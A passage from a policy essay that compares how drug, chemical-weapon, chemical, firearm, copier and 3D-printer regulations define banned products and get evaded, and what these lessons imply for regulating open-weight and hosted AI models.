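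British government advisers have now recommended a class ban on orphines as well. Class bans give a government a list of families instead of a list of molecules. That is still an improvement, since finding a new family of opioids is presumably harder than altering a molecule in a known one.

Producers can also respond to a class ban by moving production elsewhere. In 2021, China banned synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, as a class, and supplies to Europe fell. EUDA now sees signs that production has shifted to Europe, including reports of dismantled laboratories. In 2024, Dutch authorities seized over 107 kilograms of one of the drugs China's ban had made scarcer.

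A 2019 American bill would have banned opioids based on the receptor they act on. It would have covered nitazenes and orphines without anyone having to predict their structures. But morphine acts on the same receptor, so a law of this kind needs exceptions for medicines.

### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, defines the substances it bans almost entirely by their effects. It forbids people to produce, supply or import, for human consumption, any substance that affects a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Possession is an offence only in prison. Because the definition would otherwise cover coffee and beer, the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, along with activities such as health care and research. It also leaves out drugs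 that the older Misuse of Drugs Act already lists by name.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had largely ended open sales of the drugs it covered. Within six months, 332 retailers had stopped selling them and 31 "head shops", which specialised in drugs and related equipment, had closed. Many shops had stopped selling the drugs before the law took effect. Of 104 British websites that police had identified, 85 shut down, stopped selling the drugs or moved elsewhere in the EU when the ban began. Only three of the other 19 were still active by August 2017.

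Use also fell. In a household survey of England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year dropped from 0.7 percent before the Act to 0.4 percent afterwards, or from about 244,000 people to 121,000 within two years. Nearly all the change was among people who also used other illegal drugs. The Home Office infers that higher prices and lower availability mattered more than respect for the law, which seems right, since these people were already breaking drug laws.

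There was no comparable country without the ban, and police had closed many shops earlier under other laws. The government also moved an important group of synthetic cannabinoids to the Misuse of Drugs Act in December 2016. The fall recorded in the survey is large enough that the Psychoactive Substances Act probably caused much of it, but it is impossible to work out exactly how much.

Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade. In Manchester, researchers saw them appear almost immediately, often near shops that had sold the drugs. A Scottish drugs charity reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoid had risen from £7 to £12 over three years. The household survey does not cover prisoners or homeless people. Use remained widespread in prisons and increased in some places, and the evidence on homeless people was mixed.

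In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the campaign group Transform described the review as an admission of extensive failure. That is too harsh if the aim was to stop teenagers and casual users from buying untested drugs on the high street, although surveys found no significant change among children under 16. It is a fair criticism of the Act's effect on the heaviest users of these drugs.

The Act also did not end the invention of new drugs. Government laboratories identified eight new substances in Britain in the year it took effect, the same number as the year before. One reason may be that the Misuse of Drugs Act has harsher penalties, so producers still benefit from staying off its list. Producers also sell to many countries, and a British law does not remove their incentive to avoid other countries' schedules. Across Europe, however, the number of new substances fell from 98 in 2015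 to 51 in 2017, and was close to 51 in 2025.

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, shows why a ban based on a drug's effects works poorly on a product with many lawful uses. Cooks use it to whip cream and doctors use it to relieve pain, so it is easy to buy. About 2.3 percent of adults inhaled it each year before and after the Psychoactive Substances Act. Defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine, or that it wasn't psychoactive as the Act defines the term. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments for gas sold purely for recreation. In 2023, the government added nitrous oxide to the list in the Misuse of Drugs Act.

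The Home Office knew of no evidence that the Act had harmed research or other exempt activities. A study that looked for harm and found none would be stronger evidence, but the research exemption makes the absence of harm plausible. The Act mainly burdened forensic laboratories, because prosecutors have to match a seized drug to a reference substance and may need new tests to show that it is psychoactive.

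### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, because a ban on every chemical that can kill would close much of the chemical industry. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were used as weapons in the First World War, and all three have ordinary commercial uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees it, counts toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. The types and quantities of chemicals must also be consistent with the purpose. Specialists call this rule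 the general purpose criterion.

The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the Convention lists it. Switching to a different chemical therefore does not avoid the definition. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* applies this to chlorine, which becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. The Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare.

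The rule on quantities makes a claim about intentions easier to check. A laboratory can plausibly claim a protective purpose, such as testing gas masks, for a tiny amount of nerve agent but not for a warehouse full of it. By contrast, the intended-purpose test in the EU's AI Act depends largely on what a provider says about its own product.

Inspectors could not visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so the Convention also has three schedules, which list the chemicals subject to particular declarations and inspections. The OPCW stresses that the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. Some entries cover whole families of chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons or a high risk of becoming them. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals may also have to declare themselves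 and accept inspections.

The definition of a weapons factory also allows for lawful chemistry. A plant that produces a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product is not a weapons factory if the chemical makes up no more than 3 percent of the total product and the plant is open to inspection. Complying with this system takes companies time and paperwork, but it doesn't restrict the ordinary trade in chlorine and pesticides.

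In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Soviet scientists had developed the Novichok agents, which were not on the schedules at the time. The poison was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so its absence from the schedules gave the attackers no legal defence. But no state had to declare Novichok agents as Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors had less reason to look for them.

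In November 2019, the member states agreed to add several Novichok entries to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the Convention took effect. The additions applied from June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the new entries but was not among them. The schedules were out of date again, but the Convention still banned using the agent as a weapon.

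Under this system, states have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Stockpiles are large, and inspectors can count them. The Convention did much less to prevent small secret attacks or attacks with a common industrial chemical. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018. The attack violated the Convention, whose definition already covered chlorine used as a weapon.

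### Bisphenols and PFAS

Legal industries also replace restricted chemicals with similar ones. Manufacturers used bisphenol A (BPA) for years in hard plastics and in the coating of till receipts, until evidence that it disrupts hormones led to restrictions and public pressure. Many switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which differs only in the small group that joins its two ring-shaped parts. They could truthfully label the new products "BPA-free". In 2023, the EU added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern, partly because it too disrupts hormones.

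Regulators call this regrettable substitution, and it has made them more willing to restrict chemicals in groups. The most ambitious attempt concerns PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 fluorine-containing chemicals that resist heat, water and grease. They, or the substances they break down into, persist in the environment for a very long time. Companies had already replaced one of them, PFOA, with related chemicals that raised similar concerns. In January 2023, five European countries proposed restricting the whole family across Europe.

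A group restriction prevents a manufacturer from switching to the next PFAS, but it also covers some PFAS that medical devices and computer chip factories depend on. The proposal therefore includes time-limited exemptions for uses without a good alternative, and it leaves out the active ingredients of medicines. Companies that want further exemptions have to justify them. This burdens companies more than waiting for a regulator to prove that each chemical is harmful, but testing so many chemicals one by one would take decades.

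### How far the comparison carries to AI models

A law that banned AI models by name would fail even faster than a drug schedule, because a new drug takes laboratory work, while a hobbyist can retrain an open-weight model and upload it under another name in an afternoon. Courts would have the same difficulties with a ban on "substantially similar" models that they had with the Analogue Act, because further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

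A ban that describes the effect works better for models, as it does for drugs. The EU's ban on sexual images applies whichever model made the picture, so a nudifying site can't avoid it by changing models. Britain's experience suggests that under such a ban, visible businesses will close or change their products, casual users will gradually stop, and determined users will find another supplier. For sexual images, losing the casual users would be a large benefit.

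The general purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI models. A warehouse full of nerve agent is some evidence of its owner's intentions, but one copy of a model's weights is enough for any purpose, lawful or not. On a hosted model, the requests may show the purpose, as when a customer uploads hundreds of photographs of different women and asks the model to undress each one.

The largest difference is that someone has to manufacture every dose of a drug from precursors in a laboratory and then ship it. China's class bans could reduce supplies in Europe because so much of the material came from Chinese producers. European authorities also seized large amounts of precursors for one group of stimulants in 2024 and dismantled 65 illegal laboratories. Producers adapt by switching precursors as well as drugs, which EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) calls a "reactive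 replacement strategy". But they still need chemicals, equipment and a place to work, all of which police can find.

Training a leading model also takes visible resources, including a large data centre and expensive chips, so a government can supervise a developer at that stage. Once the developer has published the weights, people can copy them without a factory, shipments or chemical waste. A drug's supply can shrink as stocks run out after the main producing country bans it, but copies of a model that people have already downloaded work as well as before after a ban on its release.

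The precursors for a nerve agent can still be inspected, as can the materials for a pathogen. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers those precursors no matter which model gave the instructions for making the agent.

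## Firearms: bans on features and on what can easily be converted

Chemical-weapons law can cover unlisted substances because it depends on what the owner intends to use them for. A gun's purpose is harder to judge at the time of sale, since a rifle bought for target practice can be used just as effectively for murder. American gun laws have therefore banned some weapons by name and others by their features. Some laws also cover objects that an owner could easily convert into a restricted weapon.

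### Named models and a count of features

In September 1994, Congress imposed a ten-year ban on making, transferring or possessing certain semi-automatic guns, which it called assault weapons. A semi-automatic fires one bullet each time the shooter pulls the trigger, whereas a machine gun keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger down. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) evaluated the law for the Justice Department in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*. The law named 18 models and variations, along with shotguns that have revolving cylinders. It also banned any rifle with a detachable magazine (the container that holds the ammunition) if the rifle had at least two of five military-style features. It had similar lists of features for pistols and shotguns. Officials eventually identified 118 models and variations that the law covered.

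A company that sold a rifle with a detachable magazine and three of the listed features could remove two of those features and resume selling the rifle.

| | Original rifle | Rifle sold after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Folding or telescoping stock | No | No |
| Protruding pistol grip | Yes | Yes |
| Bayonet mount | Yes | No |
| Flash hider, or a barrel threaded for one | Yes | No |
| Grenade launcher | No | No |
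| **Listed features** | **3 (banned)** | **1 (lawful)** |
| Shots per pull of the trigger | 1 | 1 |

The new rifle fires the same ammunition at the same rate. Colt did almost exactly this with the AR-15, the assault rifle that criminals had used most often before the ban. Its Match Target rifle kept the pistol grip but had no flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount, and Koper and colleagues describe it as essentially identical to the AR-15. Intratec replaced its banned TEC-9 pistol with the AB-10, whose initials stood for "after ban".

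The law's supporters chose features that seemed useful to soldiers and criminals but unnecessary for sport or self-defence. A flash hider helps a shooter stay concealed at night, and a folding stock makes a rifle easier to hide. Supporters also argued that a pistol grip helps someone control a rifle during rapid fire. Opponents replied that the features also had legitimate uses. The features were a proxy for how suitable a gun was for attacking many people, but a company could remove most of them without making the gun much less suitable for such an attack.

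An early draft banned "substantial substitutes" for the named guns as well as exact copies, which would have prevented some of the redesigns. Legislators dropped that phrase to win more votes. The phrase would probably have covered the Match Target, but courts would then have had to decide how similar two rifles must be for one to count as a substitute, as they do with molecules under the drug analogue law.

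### What happened to gun crime

Koper and colleagues compared gun crime before and after the ban in six cities. The share of gun crimes that involved assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 percent, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. The researchers found no clear fall in crimes with assault rifles, which were rarely used in crime and which manufacturers had replaced with near copies.

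Even the largest of these falls could not have changed total gun crime much. In most studies, assault weapons were used in about 2 percent of gun crimes before the ban. A 72 percent fall would have removed them from fewer than 1.5 in every 100 gun crimes, and the offenders could have used other guns. Koper and colleagues could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent drop in gun violence. They expected the effects of renewing it to be small at best and perhaps too small to measure. But they thought it was too early for a final verdict, because the law exempted the roughly 1.5 million assault weapons that people already owned. Congress let the ban expire that September.

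Some later research does find an effect on mass shootings. UConn's *Renewing Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Prevented Mass Shootings* describes a study of the long-term trend, which estimated that the ban prevented five public mass shootings in its ten years. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, cites an estimate that keeping the ban would have prevented another 38 between 2005 and 2022. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, and mass shootings are so rare that a few can change the trend. The federal ban also limited magazine size over the same period, so a national trend cannot show which part of the law made the difference.

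The research organisation RAND (2026) conducted the widest review of the evidence, assessing 18 types of gun policy using 207 studies. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes its finding that the evidence on homicides is inconclusive for both assault weapon bans and magazine limits. "Inconclusive" means that the studies disagree or are too uncertain to settle the question, so this finding does not show that the bans do nothing. For mass shootings, RAND finds limited evidence that magazine limits help.

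### Why the magazine limit may matter more

The 1994 law also banned most new magazines that held more than ten rounds. This limit affected far more guns than the feature test. Guns with such magazines made up 14 to 26 percent of those used in crime before the ban, compared with about 2 percent for assault weapons. A magazine limit also more directly addresses the harm that legislators want to prevent, because a shooter who has to reload sooner may hit fewer people. Harry Kaiser, whose daughter survived the Annunciation shooting, told CBS News that bans like these could slow the killing before help arrives.

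Rockefeller Institute (2021), a study of state gun laws and mass public shootings, found that bans on large magazines showed promise in reducing the number of victims, while assault weapon bans did not appear to affect how often the shootings happened. This fits the idea that magazine size matters more than features, though the two findings concern different outcomes.

A magazine limit could have only a modest effect on ordinary gun crime. Koper and colleagues cite a study of handgun attacks in one city, where 3 percent of shooting incidents involved more than ten shots and produced almost 5 percent of the victims. A ten-round limit could hardly have prevented more than that 5 percent, and probably would have prevented less, since a shooter can still fire ten rounds and reload. The potential effect is larger for mass shootings. In a newer Everytown analysis covered by The Smoking Gun's *New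 Report*, mass shootings with an assault weapon or large magazine had 400 percent more victims than others. But someone who plans to shoot many people may choose such a weapon for that reason, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference.

The federal limit did not get a fair test, because it exempted magazines made before the ban. Americans had at least 25 million of these, and importers brought in another 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000. The post-ban Colt rifle could use them. In the four cities where Koper and colleagues studied this, criminals' use of guns with large magazines stayed steady or rose through at least the late 1990s.

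CBS News counted eleven states with assault weapon bans, along with Washington, D.C., and three more states that ban only large magazines. On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court heard challenges to Connecticut and Chicago-area bans on AR-15s and similar rifles. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) reported that the justices seemed closely divided. The decision could affect about a dozen states, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second* (2026).

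### Are feature bans cosmetic?

People on both sides of the gun debate have complained that the 1994 US assault weapons ban depended on cosmetic features. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* summarises opponents' argument that assault weapons work like any other semi-automatic and that the listed features were "largely cosmetic". The Violence Policy Center (2004), which wanted a stricter law, complained that manufacturers had evaded the ban by selling guns with only slight, cosmetic changes. It estimated that they had made more than a million assault weapons since 1994.

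Calling the folding stock "cosmetic" is a little inaccurate, since it makes a rifle easier to hide. But the law counted features without weighing their importance, so a company could remove the two features its customers would miss least.

One reply is that lawmakers should define the banned product by what it can do. The federal government moved in this direction with imported rifles. By 1998, foreign manufacturers were selling rifles without the military features that could still take large magazines made for military rifles. The Clinton administration then barred imports of 58 more models because they could accept those magazines. Manufacturers could no longer avoid the ban by removing a part such as a bayonet mount, because the ban now depended on what the gun could do.

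Performance rules draw political opposition because they often cover ordinary products. Before the 1994 ban, about 40 percent of semi-automatic handgun models came with a large magazine or had a version that did. A rule on magazines therefore affected many more companies and buyers than a list of military features did. The wording of a performance rule can also leave gaps, as the Supreme Court's ruling on bump stocks shows.

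### Bump stocks and the machine-gun law

Federal law has restricted machine guns since 1934 and defines one as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an accessory that lets someone fire a semi-automatic rifle almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound over 500. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, had advised more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In 2018, it reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

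In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six Supreme Court justices held that the agency had exceeded its powers. They read "function of the trigger" to mean how the trigger works rather than what the shooter does to start firing. On this reading, each shot from a rifle with a bump stock involves a separate function of the trigger, however quickly the shots follow. The majority added that such a rifle would not fire "automatically" in any case, because the shooter must keep doing more than operating the trigger.

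The government argued that this reading would make the law easy to evade. The majority replied that the statute still covered every traditional machine gun, and that a law isn't useless just because it is narrower than its purpose might suggest. Congress "could have linked" the definition to a weapon's rate of fire, but did not. Justice Alito agreed, though he thought the Congress that passed the law would have seen no real difference between the two weapons. He suggested that Congress amend the statute.

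Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought that "a single function of the trigger" naturally meant a single act by the shooter to start firing. She warned that the majority's reading would help gun users and manufacturers get around the law.

A definition based on rate of fire would have covered bump stocks, but Congress would still have had to specify how skilled the shooter is. The dissent gives about 60 rounds a minute for an ordinary person with an AR-15, up to 180 for a professional sport shooter, and 400 to 800 for a rifle with a bump stock. A limit of 300 would fall between the last two figures, but it might ban ordinary rifles if the test allowed for the most skilled shooter. Both opinions note that some people can reach very high rates with an unmodified rifle through technique alone. Tests of an AI model's capabilities also depend on the tester's skill.

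### Kits that are nearly guns

*Cargill* concerned what a gun does when someone fires it. The Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) dealt with products that cannot fire until the buyer finishes them. Companies sell kits of gun parts to assemble at home, and many sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police call the assembled guns ghost guns because they are hard to trace. Police forces and other agencies submitted about 1,600 of them for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

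The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022, the ATF adopted a rule applying this definition to some kits for building guns. The agency decides whether a kit qualifies by considering how easy the conversion is, how much time, expertise and equipment it takes, and whether the other necessary parts are available. The rule does not ban the kits, but companies that sell them need a licence and must follow the same rules as other gun dealers.

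Seven justices upheld the rule. They reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one, as when someone buys a "table" from IKEA that still needs hours of assembly. The statute also counts a starter gun, which normally fires blanks at sporting events, as a "weapon". Someone without special knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour, so the court used that as a yardstick for "readily". One popular kit easily met that standard. In a government test, a person who had never seen the kit made a pistol from it in 21 minutes.

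The court did not say exactly where the boundary lies. It compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until, at some point, it is no longer a heap. The challengers had argued that the law could never apply to a kit, so the court needed only one clear example to reject their argument, and it left harder cases for later.

In one of those cases, a federal judge in Texas struck down parts of the same rule in August 2026. According to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026), the judge found key provisions unconstitutional and too vague to enforce. Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that the judge also relied on an American tradition of making guns at home dating from colonial times. The judge could still consider whether the rule was constitutional because the Supreme Court had decided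 only whether the 1968 Act allowed it.

The order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). Future members are included, so an individual may be able to gain protection by joining. In *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'* (2026), Knighton argues from a gun-rights position that the ruling casts doubt on words like "readily" in other firearms laws.

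### California's ban on convertible pistols

California applies a conversion test to finished guns. Since 1 July 2026, a 2025 law, AB 1127, has barred licensed dealers from selling "machinegun-convertible" pistols. These are semi-automatic pistols, including many made by Glock, whose design makes them easy to convert to automatic fire. Penalties for dealers increase with each violation. The law exempts sales to the police and lets people keep the pistols they own, as Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California* explains.

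Converting a pistol in this way was already illegal, and the federal definition of a machine gun includes parts designed for conversion. California's law makes the seller responsible for a crime that someone else might commit later. *California’s AB 1127*, from the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation, objects that the law bans lawful pistols because other people may modify them illegally. Supporters reply that the manufacturer is best placed to make conversion harder.

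The law gives manufacturers a reason to redesign their pistols. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a company can redesign a pistol already on the state's approved list and submit it for testing without meeting two newer safety requirements, if it does so before 2027. This improves on the 1994 ban, because removing the design features that cause the problem should make the pistol harder to convert. But the definition still depends on particular features, so a manufacturer might find another design that avoids them and is nearly as easy to convert.

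The US Justice Department sued on the day the sales ban began, and also challenged California's list of approved handguns (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026). A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026). The ban is only five months old, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced the number of converted pistols.

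### How much work makes a modification significant

The EU's ban on sexual images raises the same problem, because it depends on whether users can produce them without "significant technical modification". In both cases, the easier the product is to modify, the more responsibility its seller bears.

The factors in the ATF's rule would apply fairly well to AI models. Switching off a filter by changing a line of code takes little time, skill or equipment, so it would probably not count as significant. Retraining is a closer case, because even when it costs little, it takes some expertise and suitable data. The Supreme Court's examples involved people without special knowledge, and by that standard retraining might still count as significant. If someone released a free tool that automated retraining, that could change, even though the developer had not altered the model.

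The alternative is to count any retraining as significant. Developers would then know in advance what they are responsible for, but the rule would not account for how easy the retraining is. California's legislators faced much the same choice with pistols and decided to hold sellers responsible for easy conversion.

The Supreme Court could compare the kit to a starter gun because Congress had put that example in the statute. The EU's regulation gives no comparable example of a modification just short of significant. The European Commission could include one in its final guidelines, which would help developers more than another general definition. The Texas ruling suggests that even a list of factors may not satisfy a judge worried about vagueness, although American rulings do not bind European courts.

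### Serial numbers, dealers and the cost of a copy

American gun laws work largely through dealers. A licensed dealer checks the buyer's background and records the sale, and the serial number lets police trace a gun they find at a crime scene. Ghost guns have no serial numbers, and the government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace their owners had been "almost entirely futile". Copies of an open-weight model are at least as hard to trace, because people can pass them on without a dealer or a serial number.

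Easy copying also makes a conversion test less informative for open-weight models than for firearms. Each pistol must be converted separately, so making conversion harder hinders everyone who wants a converted one. An open-weight model needs to be retrained only once because others can copy the result, so the amount of work involved indicates little about how hard it is for later users to get the retrained model.

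Home-printed guns are somewhat closer to open-weight models because anyone can copy their design files, but making each gun still takes a printer, material and time.

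## Copiers, 3D printers and DNA synthesisers that must refuse some jobs

In 2026, New York and California passed laws that may eventually require 3D printers to block gun designs. The same printers can make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, so they would have to block one kind of object while still printing almost anything else. Colour copiers that block banknotes already have a similar restriction, and many companies that make DNA to order check for genes from dangerous viruses and toxins.

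### Doctorow's argument

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that refuses some jobs. He started with cars, which still work as cars if a legislature bans hands-free phones in them. But a computer is useful because it can run any program that someone writes for it, and no engineer can block only the forbidden ones.

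According to Doctorow, companies instead sell an ordinary computer with extra software that monitors the owner and blocks some actions. The owner could delete this software, so the company has to hide it or lock the machine against its owner. Intruders can then use the same hiding places. He was thinking mainly of digital rights management (DRM), the locks meant to stop people from copying films and music. Such locks tend to fail because one skilled person can break them and publish the result for everyone else. He expected other industries to ask for similar locks, and conceded that some of their fears would be reasonable.

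In *3D Printer Surveillance*, security expert Schneier applied this reasoning to New York's printer law while it was still a bill. He sympathised with the bill's aims but thought it would fail for the same reason DRM does.

The argument concerns what a determined owner can do with a computer, but most owners never try to change the software that came with their machine. A block that an expert can remove may therefore still stop most people. Its effect depends on how well the machine can detect forbidden jobs and how easily people can get another machine.

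### How copiers and software recognise banknotes

In 2002, the computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out that some colour copiers detect a pattern of five small rings, which he called the EURion constellation. Many countries print the pattern on their banknotes, often disguised as part of the decoration. When one of these copiers detects the rings, it does not make a normal copy.

Some image-editing programs, scanners and printers contain a different check. Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* describes products that stop processing a picture of a banknote and show a message linking to a website on the rules for reproducing money. These products detect something other than the rings, although people first assumed they looked for those too. Murdoch showed this by automatically generating altered images and testing which ones the software still recognised. The software's makers have not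 disclosed what it detects.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which has 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members according to its *About CBCDG*, developed the detection software. It supplies the software to manufacturers, who add it to their products without needing to know how it works. The group states that several leading hardware and software companies adopted the system voluntarily. Counterfeiting is a crime whether or not the forger's equipment has the system.

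Nobody seems to have measured how much counterfeiting the system prevents. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group reports that overall levels of counterfeit currency remain low, but watermarks, holograms, special paper and alert cashiers also contribute to that. A country without the system is hard to find for comparison, because manufacturers sell much the same copiers and software around the world.

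The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) found that scanners costing a few hundred dollars or less could capture most printed material very well. Its *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) added that the best professional scanners were already so good that higher resolution would no longer help a counterfeiter. Amateurs could therefore capture a convincing image, and the detection system probably discouraged some of them. A professional could use older equipment or an image editor that lacked the system, but would still have to imitate the paper and the other security features.

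### Why banknotes are an easy case

Each central bank issues only a few banknote designs, and it can add a mark for machines to recognise. A forger can't avoid detection by changing the design, because a fake has to look like a real note to fool a shopkeeper.

The system also places little burden on manufacturers and their customers. Fairly few companies make most colour copiers and popular image editors, so the central banks could persuade them one by one. Few people have a lawful reason to copy a banknote closely, though the system can also block artists and teachers who want to use a picture of one within the rules. The check doesn't send pictures to anyone, and the central banks say it cannot track what people do with their computers.

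Doctorow's claim, read strictly, holds for banknotes, because a personal computer with a suitable program can still process a picture of one. The central banks have put the block into the machines and programs that casual counterfeiters are most likely to use. This limited ban appears to work reasonably well, but the lack of evidence on counterfeiting rates makes it hard to be confident.

AI companies can use the same approach for a few prohibited outputs, such as realistic pictures of banknotes. It helps much less with sexual images of real people, because it relies on a warning pattern like the one central banks print on their notes, and people can't put such a pattern on their faces in every photograph taken of them.

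### The printer bills of 2026

In an interview for ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg compared New York's law to the block on printing currency. He hoped other states would follow and manufacturers would then adopt the blocking technology nationwide. But neither New York nor California requires anything of printers yet, and a similar bill in Washington State failed.

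| | New York | California (AB 2047) | Washington (HB 2321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed 27 May 2026 | Signed 26 September 2026 | Died 12 March 2026 |
| What printers would have to block | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, major gun components, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, machine-gun conversion parts |
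| What has to happen first | Experts make recommendations and do not find blocking infeasible; the state issues rules | An industry standard shows that blocking is feasible; the state issues rules | The bill set a fixed starting date |
| Start of the duty | About mid-2029 if officials use all the time allowed | July 2030 if a standard exists by July 2027 and officials use all the time allowed | 1 July 2027 |

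A frame or receiver is the part of a gun that holds the firing mechanism.

New York passed its requirement as part of the state budget, as LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records. The law defines blocking technology as measures "capable of ensuring" that a printer does not start a job until an algorithm has checked and cleared the file. It covers machines that cut objects from solid material as well as those that build them in layers. According to New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a working group has a year to recommend standards. If the group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group finds otherwise.

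The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop their algorithms. Because the library could be misused, the law requires safeguards and forbids users to share its contents. The ban on selling printers without the technology takes effect a year after the state issues rules. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) provides for court orders against any seller and a $5,000 penalty per product for members of the gun industry. Gunsmiths with state and federal licences can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted printer.

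California's law began as a stricter bill. The June version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have required the state's Department of Justice to write standards by September 2028. It would have banned sales of 3D printers without blocking technology from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Removing the block to make guns would have been a crime.

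The final law dropped that crime and made the scheme depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the text. By July 2027, the department must start checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM publishes one that shows the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue rules, and the sales ban starts a year later. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, so printers may never have to block anything.

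*Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) nevertheless listed the bill among measures against "emerging threats". *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) pointed out that ASTM had not yet written the standard and that the law exempts existing machines. The exemption matters a good deal because people already own millions of printers, and a would-be gunmaker could buy one second-hand.

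Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* had the most demanding test. It would have accepted a blocking system only if even "a user with significant technical skill" could not bypass it, which is close to what Doctorow considered impossible. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as dead. Washington did pass a related bill, HB 2320, which the governor signed on 24 March, according to Governor of Washington's *Bill actions* (2026). It regulates people who make guns with printers and does not require printers to block anything. In *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo describes the bill as centred on intent and expects no notable effect on normal printing.

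### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

Fabbaloo's *3D Printing's Rule 34* (2011) predicted the difficulty of blocking gun parts. It reasoned that copiers can block currency because there are few harmful things to print on paper, apart from money and perhaps fake diplomas. But the objects that can be 3D-printed vary endlessly. A gun part also has to work but doesn't have to look authentic, so its designer can change any surface that doesn't affect its fit or function.

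Printed gun designs keep changing. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) describes how printed guns developed within about a decade from basic single-shot pistols into sophisticated, reliable firearms. A library of known files would need constant updates and even then would miss a new design until officials obtained a copy.

Supporters expect the software to look for more than exact copies. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, reports that one possible method compares the shapes and dimensions in a file with those of known gun parts. An engineering professor likened it to an app that identifies a flower from a photograph. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops such technology, called geometric search mature and ready for this use. Physna would profit from the laws, but searching for similar shapes is a real technique,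 and it should catch many slightly altered files.

A looser match also blocks more lawful objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that harmless pipes might resemble gun parts. An S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a small part that turns a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. As with filters on chatbots, even a low error rate could mean most blocked jobs are lawful, because so few people print guns. A plumber or toymaker whose job was blocked would have to find out why and how to appeal.

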